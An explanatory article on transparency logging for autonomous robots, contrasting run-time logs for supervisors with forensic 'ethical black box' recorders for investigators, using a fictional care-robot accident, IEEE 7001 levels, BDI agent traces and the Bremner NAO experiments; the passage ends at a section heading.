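# Logging for transparency in autonomous robots: run-time logs for human oversight and forensic logs after incidents

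## The two uses of a robot's log and the people who read it

A robot log is a time-stamped record of what an autonomous robot sensed, what its software inferred and decided, and what the robot did. Engineers use logs to find faults during development. Once a robot works among people, supervisors and investigators need them too. A supervisor watches one or more robots in operation and can intervene, but may have only seconds to notice a problem. An investigator establishes what happened and why after an incident, often from data the robot stored hours before anyone knew it would be needed.

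A run-time log gives the supervisor a record of the robot's state and decisions while the robot operates. A forensic log is a record that an investigator can use to reconstruct an incident afterwards. The recorder is the device or software module that collects and stores the forensic log. Both logs draw on the same events inside the robot, but a design that suits the supervisor can be useless to the investigator, and vice versa.

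Researchers first argued for the two uses of a robot's log separately. A group at the University of Bath argued for inspecting robots in real time in 2016, and Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued for a robot flight recorder in 2017. People from both efforts then worked on IEEE 7001, a standard that grades how transparent an autonomous system is to different kinds of people.

### How a robot senses, decides and acts

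*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional accident involving Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot in her flat. The robot fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is meant to call for help if she falls or stops moving. One day Rose climbs on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard, slips and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. The robot has not called anyone, and the paramedics notice it wandering between the kitchen and the living room.

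Like any robot that makes its own choices, this one has three main parts. Its sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own condition. Its decision-making software takes in those measurements and selects something to do. Its actuators, meaning the motors and other devices that produce movement or sound, carry out the selection, which changes what the sensors measure next, and the loop starts again. Real robots are messier than this, but the division shows what a log has to hold. Winfield and colleagues list the data that a recorder should store for Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Sorted by stage, the list comes to this:

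- From sensing: sampled and compressed camera images, sound from the microphones, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen.
- From deciding: the high-level decisions of the robot's software, and the text that its speech recogniser produced from what the microphones picked up.
- From acting: the commands that the control system sent to the motors, the measured positions of the joints, the robot's speech and whatever appeared on its screen.
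- From the robot's general condition: battery level, Wi-Fi and internet connection, and position within the flat.

Some of these seemingly redundant entries help locate a fault. Suppose Rose calls for help and nothing happens. If the log contains her voice but the recogniser's text is empty, the fault is in the speech recognition. If the text is correct but the robot made no call, the fault is in a later step, either the decision or the phone connection. Similarly, comparing a motor command with the joint position shows whether the arm moved as commanded.

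### Beliefs, plans and learned controllers

A log of sensors and motors alone leaves out what comes between them, the software's beliefs. A belief here is something the robot's software treats as true of the world or of itself, and it may be false. The word does not imply consciousness. Rose's robot might believe that Rose is in the living room because a motion sensor reported her there an hour ago, when she is in fact on the kitchen floor. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into the discrete statements a program can reason with. Two robots with identical sensor data can therefore hold different beliefs, and an investigator who has only the sensor data has to guess what the robot believed.

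A plan is a sequence of steps towards a goal. The robot's plan for getting help to Rose might be to drive to her, ask whether she is all right, wait for an answer and then phone her family. The executed plan contains only the steps the robot carried out, not every step it proposed or had authority to take. If the robot reached Rose, asked its question and then stopped, the executed plan does not include the phone call that was in the plan it chose.

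Some robots store all of this explicitly. A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). In each reasoning cycle, it updates its beliefs from new sensor data, selects a rule or plan whose conditions those beliefs satisfy, and acts on it. Rose's robot might have a rule to raise the alarm if Rose is on the floor and has not answered. Since the beliefs and the rule are separate items in memory, the recorder can copy them almost word for word. An investigator can later find that the belief "Rose is on the floor" was missing in every cycle that afternoon, so the rule never applied. Charisi and colleagues describe one architecture in which a reasoning program of this broad type makes the discrete decisions and a conventional control layer underneath steers the machine.

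A learned controller has no explicit list of beliefs or rules to copy into a log. It is a neural network that turns sensor data and instructions into actions. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and the robot's behaviour results from all of them together. If such a network ran Rose's robot, it would turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, with no line in between that reads "Rose is on the floor". Engineers can still record the inputs, the outputs and the numbers inside the network, but those numbers may not give a reason for the robot's action. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, thought it "more or less impossible" to learn from a network's internal structure why it makes a particular decision, and noted that designers could avoid the problem by not using neural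 networks. Many robot builders have since chosen to use them. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* (2025) reviews robots directed by large language models, a class of machine that hardly existed when Winfield and Jirotka wrote.

### What each reader needs

The table compares the two logs by what their readers have to do with them.

| | Run-time log | Forensic log |
|---|---|---|
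| Reader | The supervisor | The investigator |
| Question | What is the robot doing, and do I need to step in? | What happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat? |
| Time available | Seconds | Days or weeks for an inquiry within one organisation, months or years for a national one |
| Completeness | A selection that one person can take in while watching | As much as storage and privacy allow, including data that seemed irrelevant at the time |
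| Retention | Until the situation has passed | Long enough to cover the causes and the delay before anyone discovers the accident |
| Harm if the log fails | Nobody intervenes, or the supervisor trusts a faulty robot | The cause stays unknown, the fault recurs, and blame may fall on the wrong person |

The investigator's three questions and the length of inquiries come from practice in aviation and healthcare, which Winfield and colleagues use as their model. They also cite research on how operators of automated systems can become "moral crumple zones" after an accident, taking the blame for errors that were not entirely in their control. A record of what the machine did is one of the few defences these operators have.

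Aircraft and car recorders both use a ring buffer, fixed storage in which the newest record overwrites the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, a car's as little as 30 seconds. In Rose's case the investigators extract 24 hours of data, which show that the robot's link to the flat's central hub had been dropping in and out over the whole period, including the time of the fall. They also show that its cameras and navigation sensors were producing erroneous readings, almost certainly because a cleaner had repeatedly wiped the robot with disinfectant. A 30-second buffer would have captured neither pattern, and it would have overwritten the record of the fall long before the neighbour arrived. A recorder that saved its contents only when the robot detected an accident would have saved nothing, because the robot never detected the fall.

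In the same 24 hours, the robot made several requests for help, which it spoke aloud because it could not reach the hub. Rose received this run-time information promptly, but she most likely did not understand the problem and could not have fixed it. The forensic log worked in this story, but the run-time message went to the wrong reader. The investigators recommend that the robot send such an alert to a maintenance engineer over a backup connection.

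### The case for an ethical black box

Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, presented their proposal at a robotics conference in July 2017. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status. Jirotka's later summary, in bidt's *Responsible robotics: what could possibly go wrong*, adds the system's key decisions. They named the device the ethical black box because, in the words of the 2020 paper, "it would be unethical not to have one". The name is a little unfortunate, since computer scientists also call a neural network a black box when nobody can see how it works, while the recorder is meant to help people see what happened inside a robot.

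Winfield and Jirotka wrote in 2018 that a machine cannot be responsible for harm, so responsibility has to rest with the people who designed, made, maintained or used the robot. Deciding which of them to hold accountable requires knowing why the robot acted as it did. A bad decision based on good sensor data suggests a software fault. If the decision was reasonable but the data was bad, the responsible person may be whoever damaged the sensors or whoever failed to test for damage. The evidence that distinguishes these cases is inside the robot and disappears within moments unless a recorder copies it. Without one, Rose's family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which has an interest in the answer. Winfield and Jirotka add that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency. They point to aviation, where passengers trust airliners partly because capable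 people investigate crashes publicly.

Claims for the recorder vary in strength. Winfield (2017), in a blog post also titled *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, wrote that proper investigation of robot accidents would be impossible without one. The 2018 paper makes a weaker claim, that the recorder would greatly help but would not guarantee that anyone discovers the reason for a decision. The weaker claim fits Rose's case better. Rose and the other witnesses supplied much of the explanation, including the chair, the fall-alarm bracelet she had forgotten to put on and the cleaner's disinfectant, but none of them could have supplied the failing connection and its timing. The story comes from advocates of the recorder, so it illustrates their argument without testing it. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, came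 somewhat closer to a test by staging an accident with a volunteer in an exoskeleton and having other volunteers investigate it from interviews and recorder data.

According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in driverless cars gave investigators data on what went wrong but not on why. A recorder supports accountability only if it captures decisions, and preferably the reasons for them, as well as speeds and positions. Charisi and colleagues caution that transparency is not the same as accountability. Someone must also have the power to demand the log and act on it.

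The aviation model is also hard to reconcile with using logs to assign responsibility. Air accident investigators work to prevent the next accident, and in many cases nobody may use the evidence they collect to punish individuals or sue companies, because people who fear punishment stop reporting honestly. Winfield and colleagues endorse that separation in 2020, but the 2017 proposal recommends the recorder partly to establish responsibility. Separate inquiries could perhaps use the same data under different rules. But a manufacturer that expects its log to be used in a liability claim still has a motive to record as little as the law permits.

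### Real-time inspection

The argument for a live view began with a different worry, that people rely on robots they do not understand. *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016) describes two problems that can arise with a care robot. Patients who distrust the robot keep it away and miss their treatment unless a human overseer notices and intervenes, while those who trust it too much keep using it after it has malfunctioned. Both groups need calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot for what it can do and knowing its limits.

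In 2011, a group including Bryson and Winfield wrote the Principles of Robotics, a short set of rules, for a British research council. One principle holds that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Theodorou and colleagues objected that a manufacturer could satisfy this wording with online technical documentation, leaving the user to find, read and understand it. They instead defined transparency as an "always-on" mechanism that reports the robot's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. A person should be able to call up the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, as well as any unexpected events such as error messages.

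A robot can log events faster than a person can follow them. Some robots run a reactive plan, which picks each step afresh from current sensor readings, and they may call the plan's elements thousands of times a minute, too often for a spoken commentary to report. Theodorou and colleagues suggest drawing the plan as a diagram whose elements blink as the robot calls them, and the Bath group later built a display named ABOD3 that does this. Theodorou and colleagues also want the level of detail to vary with the robot and its user. A developer needs raw sensor values, but earlier research suggested that people without a technical background neither understand nor remember them. For a swarm of small robots, one summary of the whole group may be all that a person can follow. For a military robot with a professional operator, they would display and store as much as possible.

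The 2016 paper argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own. Its main support is a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who received extra feedback about a system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. The study is good evidence for telling supervisors about errors, but weaker evidence for showing them an animated display of the robot's decisions. It also does not show whether a supervisor with such a display would step in soon enough. The paper calls for further testing and acknowledges that transparency can make some robots less useful, such as a companion robot whose benefit depends on a child's attachment to it.

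Still, one use they have in mind resembles an investigator's work. A developer who sees an odd action should be able to trace it back through the plan elements to the sensor reading that triggered it. If someone stores that trace as well as displaying it, it becomes part of a forensic log. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) instead keeps the two purposes apart, treating the ethical black box as a separate aspect of transparency that concerns traceability and verification.

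### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, authorised work on a transparency standard in December 2016, with Winfield chairing the working group. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and its co-authors include Theodorou and Wortham. The standard is thus largely the work of people who already favoured recorders and live inspection, so its requirements for both are not independent evidence that they help.

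The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information has to be honest and relevant to the causes of an action, and it has to come in a form that means something to its recipient. By this definition a perfect log is not transparent to a user who cannot read it. The working group accordingly defined separate levels for five groups of stakeholders:

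- users of the system
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- incident and accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor checks whether the property required at each level is demonstrably present or absent. Many of the standard's requirements do not involve logs. For example, level 1 for bystanders requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. The levels for lawyers concern the manufacturer's quality management and ethical risk assessments.

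IEEE (2022) published the finished standard on 4 March 2022, after its board approved it in December 2021. The standard remains active and free to read, and IEEE's listing in the ANSI webstore shows no amendments or corrections. Its stated scope covers physical systems, such as care robots, and software, such as medical diagnosis tools. The levels below come from the 2021 paper's abbreviated version of the draft for robots, so a manufacturer that wants to claim a level should use the exact wording of the published standard.

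For end users the levels are alternatives, and a designer can provide a higher one without those beneath it.

1. The manufacturer provides a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances. This needs no log.
2. The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation. This needs no log either.
3. The robot has a "why did you just do that?" function, which explains its previous action in speech or on a screen. The draft does not mention a log here, but the robot cannot answer truthfully unless it has kept the action and what led to it, at least for a short while.
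4. The robot has a "what would you do if…?" function. It needs a way to run the decision-making software on an imagined situation, and no record of past ones.
5. The draft leaves this level undefined.

For investigators the levels are cumulative, and every one of them depends on a recording.

1. A recording device captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back. A camera with storage would do, and it would reveal nothing about the robot's decisions.
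2. A data logging system keeps a date- and time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs.
3. The logging system conforms to an open or industry standard, and it also records high-level decisions.
4. It records the reasons for those decisions too.
5. The designers give investigators tools to help visualise the log.

In Rose's case, level 2 would have preserved the bad camera data and the robot's speech. Level 3 would also have shown that the robot never chose to raise the alarm, and level 4 would have shown that this was because it had not registered a fall. Level 4 is hard to implement because the recorder needs access to internal processes that a robot's ordinary programming interface does not expose. Level 3 was awkward in 2021 because robots in general had no standard for event recorders, although cars did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield et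 al., 2022) offered a draft standard.

These lists contain less for a supervisor than for an investigator. The draft describes users as non-experts, and levels 3 and 4 of the user scale provide answers on request. None of the five levels requires the always-on view that Theodorou and colleagues had called for, and a supervisor who does not yet know that something is wrong has no reason to ask the robot a question. A robot could therefore reach the top of the investigators' scale while giving its supervisor no live information.

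A robot can comply with the draft without keeping any log. It has to reach level 1 for only one group, so a robot with a good manual and no recorder would qualify. The working group considered a bare claim of compliance misleading and wanted manufacturers to state the level for each group. The level a robot should reach depends on the harm it could do, which an ethical risk assessment has to establish. In one worked example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum robots settles on level 3 for investigators, on the grounds that the machine has few behaviours and does not learn, so a log of reasons would add little. The same reasoning strongly supports level 4 for a care robot, which has many behaviours and a vulnerable user.

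The working group did not fully agree on whether a plain log is enough or whether the information should arrive as an explanation. An explanation is easier to use, but it is the system's interpretation of its own behaviour and may contain errors or bias. The members knew of research in which explanations made people trust a model too much. They also found neural networks especially hard to fit into the scheme, because a person may be able to inspect every part of a network and still not understand what it does. The investigators' scale reduces the risk from a faulty explanation because its levels are cumulative. A log at level 4 must still contain the sensor inputs, commands and outputs of level 2, so an investigator can check the robot's stated reason against the data it had at the time.

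## Recording what the robot believed, considered and did

### What sensor and motor data leave out

A log of positions and motor commands would not explain why a robot moved as it did. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes two laboratory runs with the same small humanoid robot. The arena held one safe object, one object that the researchers had designated dangerous, and a second robot that stood still in place of a person. In both runs the first robot's objective was to walk to the dangerous object. When the objective came from its own controller, it walked to the safe object instead. When it believed that the human had commanded it to go, it walked to the dangerous one, because its rules put obedience above self-protection.

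Recording the user's commands would close that gap but not others. In two later runs the robot intervened to keep the stand-in away from danger, choosing a different place each time. The scene was the same, but the researchers had added rules and shortened the safety distances. An investigator could not have discovered these changes even from perfect sensor data.

Bremner and colleagues conclude that a person must be able to follow how the software got from sensor data to a conclusion, in terms similar to those people use to justify their own actions. Winfield and Jirotka's original proposal refers to "relevant internal status", and the designer has to work out what is relevant. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield called the recorder conceptually very simple. The device is simple because it only logs data, but choosing which data to log is harder.

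The recorder also has to keep some history. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) cites earlier work on programs built from beliefs and goals, which found that the most frequent failure was that the agent did not select the right action. The fault behind this failure usually lay in a much earlier state.

### One reasoning cycle, step by step

Programmers still use BDI agents on robots, and the agents' explicit beliefs and rules suit this kind of record. *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*, for example, applies Jason, a BDI programming system, to a real-world delivery task. The reasoning cycle varies in detail between languages, but the recorder can log something from each step. Suppose Rose's care robot had driven into the kitchen after her fall and seen her.

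1. **New percepts.** A percept is a piece of information that has just arrived from outside the agent, such as "person lying down, kitchen". The recorder should store the percept, the sensor it came from and the time of measurement, which may be earlier than the time at which the agent read it. It should also store percepts that have ended.
2. **The belief base.** This is the full set of beliefs that the agent holds. For each belief added or removed, the log needs its origin. "Rose is on the floor" might come from the camera, from an inference, from something a carer typed in, or from the original program.
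3. **Goals.** The recorder should note which goals the agent gained, achieved or dropped, and who or what set them. Some languages delete an achieved goal automatically, so a log of the agent's actions alone would miss the deletion.
4. **Applicable rules.** These are the rules whose conditions the current beliefs satisfy. Here the rule "ask Rose whether she is all right" applies, while the rule for raising the alarm does not, because the robot has no belief yet that she has failed to answer. Many agents simply take the first applicable rule on their list, so the log should keep the order.
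5. **Options rejected.** The robot could ask its question from the doorway or drive closer first. The recorder should store both options, their scores and the comparison that eliminated the loser.
6. **The option chosen.** The entry needs the rule that made the choice and the goal it serves.
7. **The command sent.** This is what left the reasoning program for the control layer underneath, with its own time stamp. It is evidence that the agent gave an instruction, and not yet that the robot moved.

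The log also needs an entry when a cycle ends without a choice. In BDIPython, the programming library that Bremner and colleagues wrote for their robot, a rule that picks the best option does not apply if the comparisons yield no clear winner. The robot might then stand still, which would look the same as having nothing to do unless the log recorded the failed comparison.

### An ethical layer that keeps a log

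The robots in the Bremner experiments were two NAOs, a commercial humanoid model. A typical robot controller has a layer that sets goals, a layer that breaks goals into tasks such as walking to an object, and a layer that turns tasks into motor actions. The team inserted an ethical layer between tasks and actions, with four modules:

- A simulation module predicts what would happen to the robot and the human under each proposed task.
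- An ethical decision module, which is a BDI agent, compares the predictions and selects a task.
- A planner module generates further tasks if every task on offer would let the human come too close to danger.
- A recorder, the team's version of the ethical black box, stores the output of the other modules.

The team used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the rules. A robot must not harm a human or allow harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The team chose these laws because they are familiar and have a clear order of priority, but does not consider them a workable code of ethics.

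The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, with dangerous object A and safe object B on the side opposite the robots. Four cameras tracked the robots' positions 30 times a second. The ethical layer ran at about 1 Hz, a rate that the team found by trial to be quick enough without overloading the NAO's controller. At each pass the recorder stored, with time stamps:

- the locations from the tracking system
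- the options, meaning the places to which the robot could walk
- the score of each option on each measure, such as the human's predicted distance from danger
- the belief base
- the rule that the agent executed, the results of any comparisons, and the plan that went to the controller

An earlier version of the robot combined the separate scores for each option into one number, which made its decisions harder to understand and verify. An investigator could see from the total which option won, but not whether the robot had traded the human's safety against its own.

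The ethical robot could walk at about 4 centimetres a second and the stand-in at half that speed, so little changed between decisions. A robot moving at a metre a second would cover a metre between entries if it logged as often. It would need to decide more often, and its log would grow accordingly.

The team ran five experiments without changing the robots' controllers between the first four.

| Experiment | Stand-in for the human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
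|---|---|---|---|
| Self Preservation | Stands still | A, from its own controller | Walked to B, because A was dangerous to it |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by human command | Walked to A despite the danger |
| Save Human | Walks towards A | B, from its own controller | Intercepted the stand-in, then walked to B |
| Save Human and Obey | Walks towards A | A, by human command | Intercepted the stand-in, then walked to A |
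| Save Human with Supplementary Rules | Walks towards A | B, from its own controller | Intercepted much closer to A, then walked to B |

The paper presents one trial of each experiment and describes it as representative of several with the same settings. Its explanation of each choice comes directly from the logs. This is decent evidence that a recorder can capture the reasons for a robot's choices in a very small world, but much weaker evidence that the log would help after an accident, because the people reading it had built the robot and already knew what it was supposed to do. Bremner (2019), in *Verifiable autonomy*, published the data, collected in December 2017, as a 720-kilobyte archive that others can check.

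Because the rules were explicit, the team could also apply model checking, in which a program explores every possible combination of inputs and tests whether a given property always holds. With two options, checking each of the three laws took less than a minute. With three, the team gave up after a week, then added assumptions about the inputs and finished in roughly three days per law. One assumption was that if the robot ranks option 1 above option 2 and option 2 above option 3, it also ranks 1 above 3. The proof covers only situations in which such assumptions hold. The team points to a method for monitoring them while the robot operates. Any alarm from such a monitor belongs in the log, because the robot is then making choices that nobody has verified.

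### The "Save Human" experiment as a log

In Save Human, the stand-in walked towards A while the robot's own objective was B. Nobody had given the robot a command. The danger threshold was 1.5 metres for both robots, although the researchers counted a robot as having met danger only within 1 metre of A. The extra half-metre allowed for errors in the simulation. The paper prints no raw scores, but its account is detailed enough to set out the first decision in order:

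1. The tracking system supplies the stand-in's position and direction of travel.
2. The robot extends that direction as a straight line and finds that A is the object closest to the line. It takes A to be the human's goal, and therefore believes that the human is in danger.
3. The task layer proposes walking to A or to B. The simulation predicts that the human would come within 1.5 metres of A in either case.
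4. The agent adds the belief that it needs new tasks. This belief satisfies the condition of a rule that triggers the planner.
5. The planner returns three points on the human's predicted path. Point i1 is the earliest that the robot can reach in time, and i2 and i3 lie further along at equal spacing.
6. The simulation scores the new points, and the agent compares all five options.
7. The agent adds the belief that i1 is its current task. The action layer reads this belief and starts walking.

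The comparison in step 6 came out as follows.

| Option | Does the human stay outside the 1.5 m threshold? | Robot's own distance from A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Not decisive | Rejected under law 1 |
| B | No | Not decisive | Rejected under law 1 |
| i1 | Yes | Under 1.5 m, but further away than at i2 | Selected |
| i2 | Yes | Under 1.5 m, and closer than at i1 | Rejected under law 3 |
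| i3 | No | Not decisive | Rejected under law 1 |

The robot chose i1 because i1 protected the human well enough and put the robot in less danger than i2 did. When two options both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from A, the program treats them as equal on that measure, even if one keeps the human further away, and moves on to the next law. An investigator who had the scores but not the thresholds might think that the robot had ignored a difference in human safety.

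The robot skipped law 2 here because it did not believe that a human had commanded it. The log should record that the comparison did not take place, since a blank could also mean lost data. It should also identify the exact code and threshold values in force, because a robot's documentation can easily contain errors. In the paper's formal definition of these comparisons, for example, the inequalities run the opposite way from the accompanying prose, apparently by mistake.

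The simulated travel times were inaccurate, so the robot approached the stand-in from the side instead of getting onto its path ahead of it, as planned. The target point also shifted as the robot replanned. The stand-in still stopped, because it halted whenever the robots came within half a metre of each other. The robot then no longer believed that the human was in danger and continued to B.

The run with supplementary rules had a different result. The researchers reduced the danger thresholds to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured a longer wait at the meeting point if the human was still far from danger. Points i1 and i2 were now safe enough for both the human and the robot. The robot selected i2, where it would wait longer, and reached the human's path in time.

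### Answering "Why did you do that?" from the log

Few people could work through entries like these unaided, even for one decision. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a prototype that uses the record to answer users' questions about agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language. While the agent runs, the software stores a trace, a time-ordered list of events in the agent's reasoning. These events include receiving a percept, finding that a rule's condition holds, selecting a plan, adding a goal and executing an action.

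The search runs backwards. Suppose a user asks why a robot in a search scenario lifted some rubble.

1. The software finds the most recent event before the lift in which the agent selected a plan containing that action.
2. It looks up the condition that allowed the agent to use the plan, and reports the beliefs that satisfied it, for example that the robot was at position (5, 5).
3. It finds the new goal or belief that had prompted the agent to look for a plan.
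4. It stops there and presents the answer. The user can click on the belief about the position to ask why the robot held it, and the search then continues, if necessary, back to a percept or to the start of the program.

An agent may alternate between goals, so events from different goals can be mixed together in the trace. Each intention has a number, and the search follows only events with the matching number. Otherwise, it could explain the lift by a plan that the robot had selected for another goal. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's terms into ordinary phrases.

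Koeman and colleagues describe log files as the obvious way to look backwards through a program's run, but note that they tend to be verbose and that producing them can slow the program significantly. Both problems get worse if the file has to contain everything needed to understand an event. The prototype tries to avoid this by storing selected events, and it keeps the trace separate from the explanation. For example, the explanation doesn't mention that the earlier steps of a plan succeeded, because Koeman and colleagues thought end users would not regard this as a reason. An investigator might well want that information, and can still consult the trace.

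The prototype cannot yet answer questions about why something did not happen. This is a serious gap for accident investigation, since the main question about Rose's robot is why it did not call anyone. The raw trace can partly help. In one example, a small wheeled robot had registered both an obstacle and a press of its switch. Two rules applied, one for stopping and one for reporting the obstacle sensor's reading, and the agent selected the stopping rule because it came first on the list. The trace also listed the reporting rule as applicable but not selected, which explains why the robot did not report the reading.

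The Gwendolen trace, however, stores a condition only if it succeeds. If the condition of Rose's alarm rule had failed in every cycle, the trace would contain no entry for it, and an investigator would have to rebuild the beliefs at each moment and test the rule by hand. For a few rules that protect people, it seems worth also logging each failure and the belief that was missing.

There is little evidence so far on how well the button works for its users. The developers of a program that steers an inspection drone between the legs of oil rigs looked at sample explanations and thought their users would find them helpful, but had not carried out a formal evaluation. Explaining single actions is also easier than explaining complex sequences of robot decisions and beliefs over time, which Love et al. (2026) still list as a research question.

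### A minimum record of plans and control

The log entry "plan: walk to i1" is ambiguous. It could refer to a plan proposed by a person or part of the system, a plan authorised by a person or module entitled to do so, or the plan the robot executed. In Save Human, the robot's software proposed five destinations and the ethical layer authorised i1. The robot then walked a route with a moving target and arrived from the side. An investigator who mistook the authorised plan for the executed one would be wrong about where the robot was.

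The distinction matters even more for a robot that needs consent. Suppose Rose's robot may phone her family only if she agrees or a carer has approved it in advance. If the robot didn't call, it may never have proposed a call, it may have proposed one but lacked permission, or it may have had permission but the phone connection failed. These cases need different fixes, and a log with a single field for the plan may not show which one occurred.

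The record also has to show who was in control. A carer may steer the robot by hand while its software continues to produce plans. Without this information, the log would show the plan "go to the living room" alongside a drive into the bedroom, and the robot would appear to have malfunctioned. A minimum record for each decision could look like this.

| Entry | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Context | Time, cycle number, software version, rules and thresholds in force |
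| Percepts | What arrived or ended, from which sensor, and when the sensor measured it |
| Beliefs | Each belief added or removed, with its origin |
| Goal | The goal, its number, and who or what set it |
| Proposed plans | Every option, who or what proposed it, its scores, and why it lost if it did |
| Protective rules | Whether the condition of each held and, if not, which belief was missing |
| Authorised plan | The plan, who or what authorised it, and any limits on the permission |
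| Executed plan | The start, end and result of each step, and any intervention by a lower layer |
| Control | Who or what was commanding the robot, and every change of control |

Most of these entries come from the Bremner recorder or the Gwendolen trace. The separate entries for permission and for changes of control do not, so their value is supported by the argument above but not by a trial. They take little storage space because they change rarely compared with sensor readings.

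If the robot simulates its options, the recorder should also keep the predicted outcome of the chosen one. An investigator can then compare the prediction with the measured result to distinguish a bad choice from a reasonable choice based on a bad prediction. The sideways approach in Save Human, for example, was a prediction problem. *Explainability and self-disclosure for robot ethical introspection* (Seidita and Chella, 2023) describes robots that simulate an action before executing it and look for another if the simulated result does not meet the goal. The paper outlines ongoing work and reports no tests.

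### Full snapshots or changes only

A recorder can copy the whole belief base at every cycle or store only the beliefs that have changed. Bremner and colleagues recorded the whole belief base, which was reasonable for a robot that had few beliefs and made one decision a second. Doing so creates too much overhead for larger and faster agents. Koeman and colleagues measured this overhead in their 2017 debugging study with four agents that played a fast-moving computer game. The table gives averages over ten one-minute runs for the four agents together.

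| What the software stored | Reasoning cycles completed per minute | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Inputs only (percepts and messages) | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Inputs and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus locations in the program code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The full state at every cycle | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording full snapshots took almost a hundred times as much storage as recording only the changes, and it cut the number of reasoning cycles by about 90 per cent. A recorder that slowed a robot that much would change how the robot behaved. Recording only the changes reduced the number of cycles by about 9 per cent, and an investigator could still recover any earlier state by applying the changes in order. Replaying a minute of history this way took about half a second.

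Storing only the inputs takes even less space, but an investigator then has to regenerate the beliefs by replay, which means running the inputs through the software again. Replay took about 2.5 seconds per minute of operation. The bigger problem is that the same inputs can produce different beliefs if the program picks at random between equally good rules or if several processes run at once. Robots usually run several processes, so a log of changes is safer.

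The researchers also tested whether the recorder affected what the agents did. They ran 126 student-written systems, which controlled robots in a simulated block-moving task, almost 23,000 times in total. Every failure that occurred without the recorder also occurred with it, and they found no significant difference in how many runs it took to reproduce the failures. For groups of agents, reproducing all the known failures took 11 runs on average and up to 300 in a few cases, which is a good reason not to count on making a robot repeat its mistake after an accident.

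These agents were programs in games, so the figures do not transfer directly to a robot that also has to process camera images on a small computer. A log of changes is also vulnerable to missing entries. If one is lost, every later state that an investigator rebuilds may be wrong, and if the starting state is lost, there is nothing to apply the changes to. The sensible compromise is to record every change and add a full snapshot at intervals, with serial numbers that reveal gaps. The interval depends on how much storage the recorder has.

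### False beliefs, missed events and unlogged reasons

Even a complete record of this kind can mislead, because the robot's beliefs may be false even when they are logged accurately. The Bremner robot inferred the human's goal from the direction of travel, and assumed that people walk in straight lines to objects and do not know which ones are dangerous. If someone knew about the danger and meant to turn away before reaching A, the robot would still have logged "human's goal: A".

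In the same experiments, if the stand-in was motionless, the robot inferred no goal for it and therefore believed that it was safe. This was harmless in an arena where the only danger was walking towards an object, but a care robot with the same rule would record that Rose was safe if she were lying still on the kitchen floor. Model checking would not catch the error, because it shows only that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. An investigator needs the evidence behind a belief as well as the belief, and preferably evidence from outside the robot. In the experiments, the same tracking system supplied data for both the robot's decisions and the log, so a tracking error would have corrupted both in the same way.

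An event that the robot never perceived leaves no entry. An investigator who has only the logged beliefs cannot tell whether Rose did not fall, the robot's sensors missed the fall, or the recorder lost the data. Gwendolen makes this harder because it removes a perception-based belief as soon as the agent stops perceiving what the belief is about. If the camera fails, "Rose is in the kitchen" disappears from the belief base just as it would if she had walked out. The recorder therefore needs to log regularly whether each sensor was working and which area it covered, so that investigators can distinguish a working camera that detected nobody from one that delivered no images.

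Finally, the reason for an action may lie outside the software that the recorder covers. In the Obedience experiment, the robot was ordered to walk to A, but low-level collision avoidance stopped it half a metre short. The ethical layer's decision had not changed, and nothing in its beliefs or rules explains the stop. A log of that layer alone would therefore make it look as if the robot had disobeyed. Any layer that can stop or alter a movement has to write its own log entries, timestamped by the same clock, so that an investigator can line them up.

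The agent's own records can have the same gap. In BDIPython, the programmer decides which information to store as beliefs and which to calculate while testing a rule. Calculated values never appear in the belief base, although they may decide the outcome. Bremner and colleagues avoided this problem by logging the results of the comparisons separately. The gap is wider when a neural network supplies the percepts. If the camera software mistakenly reports "person standing", the log can show that the agent received that percept, but not why the network produced it.

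## Recording the decisions of robots controlled by neural networks

### From image and instruction to movement

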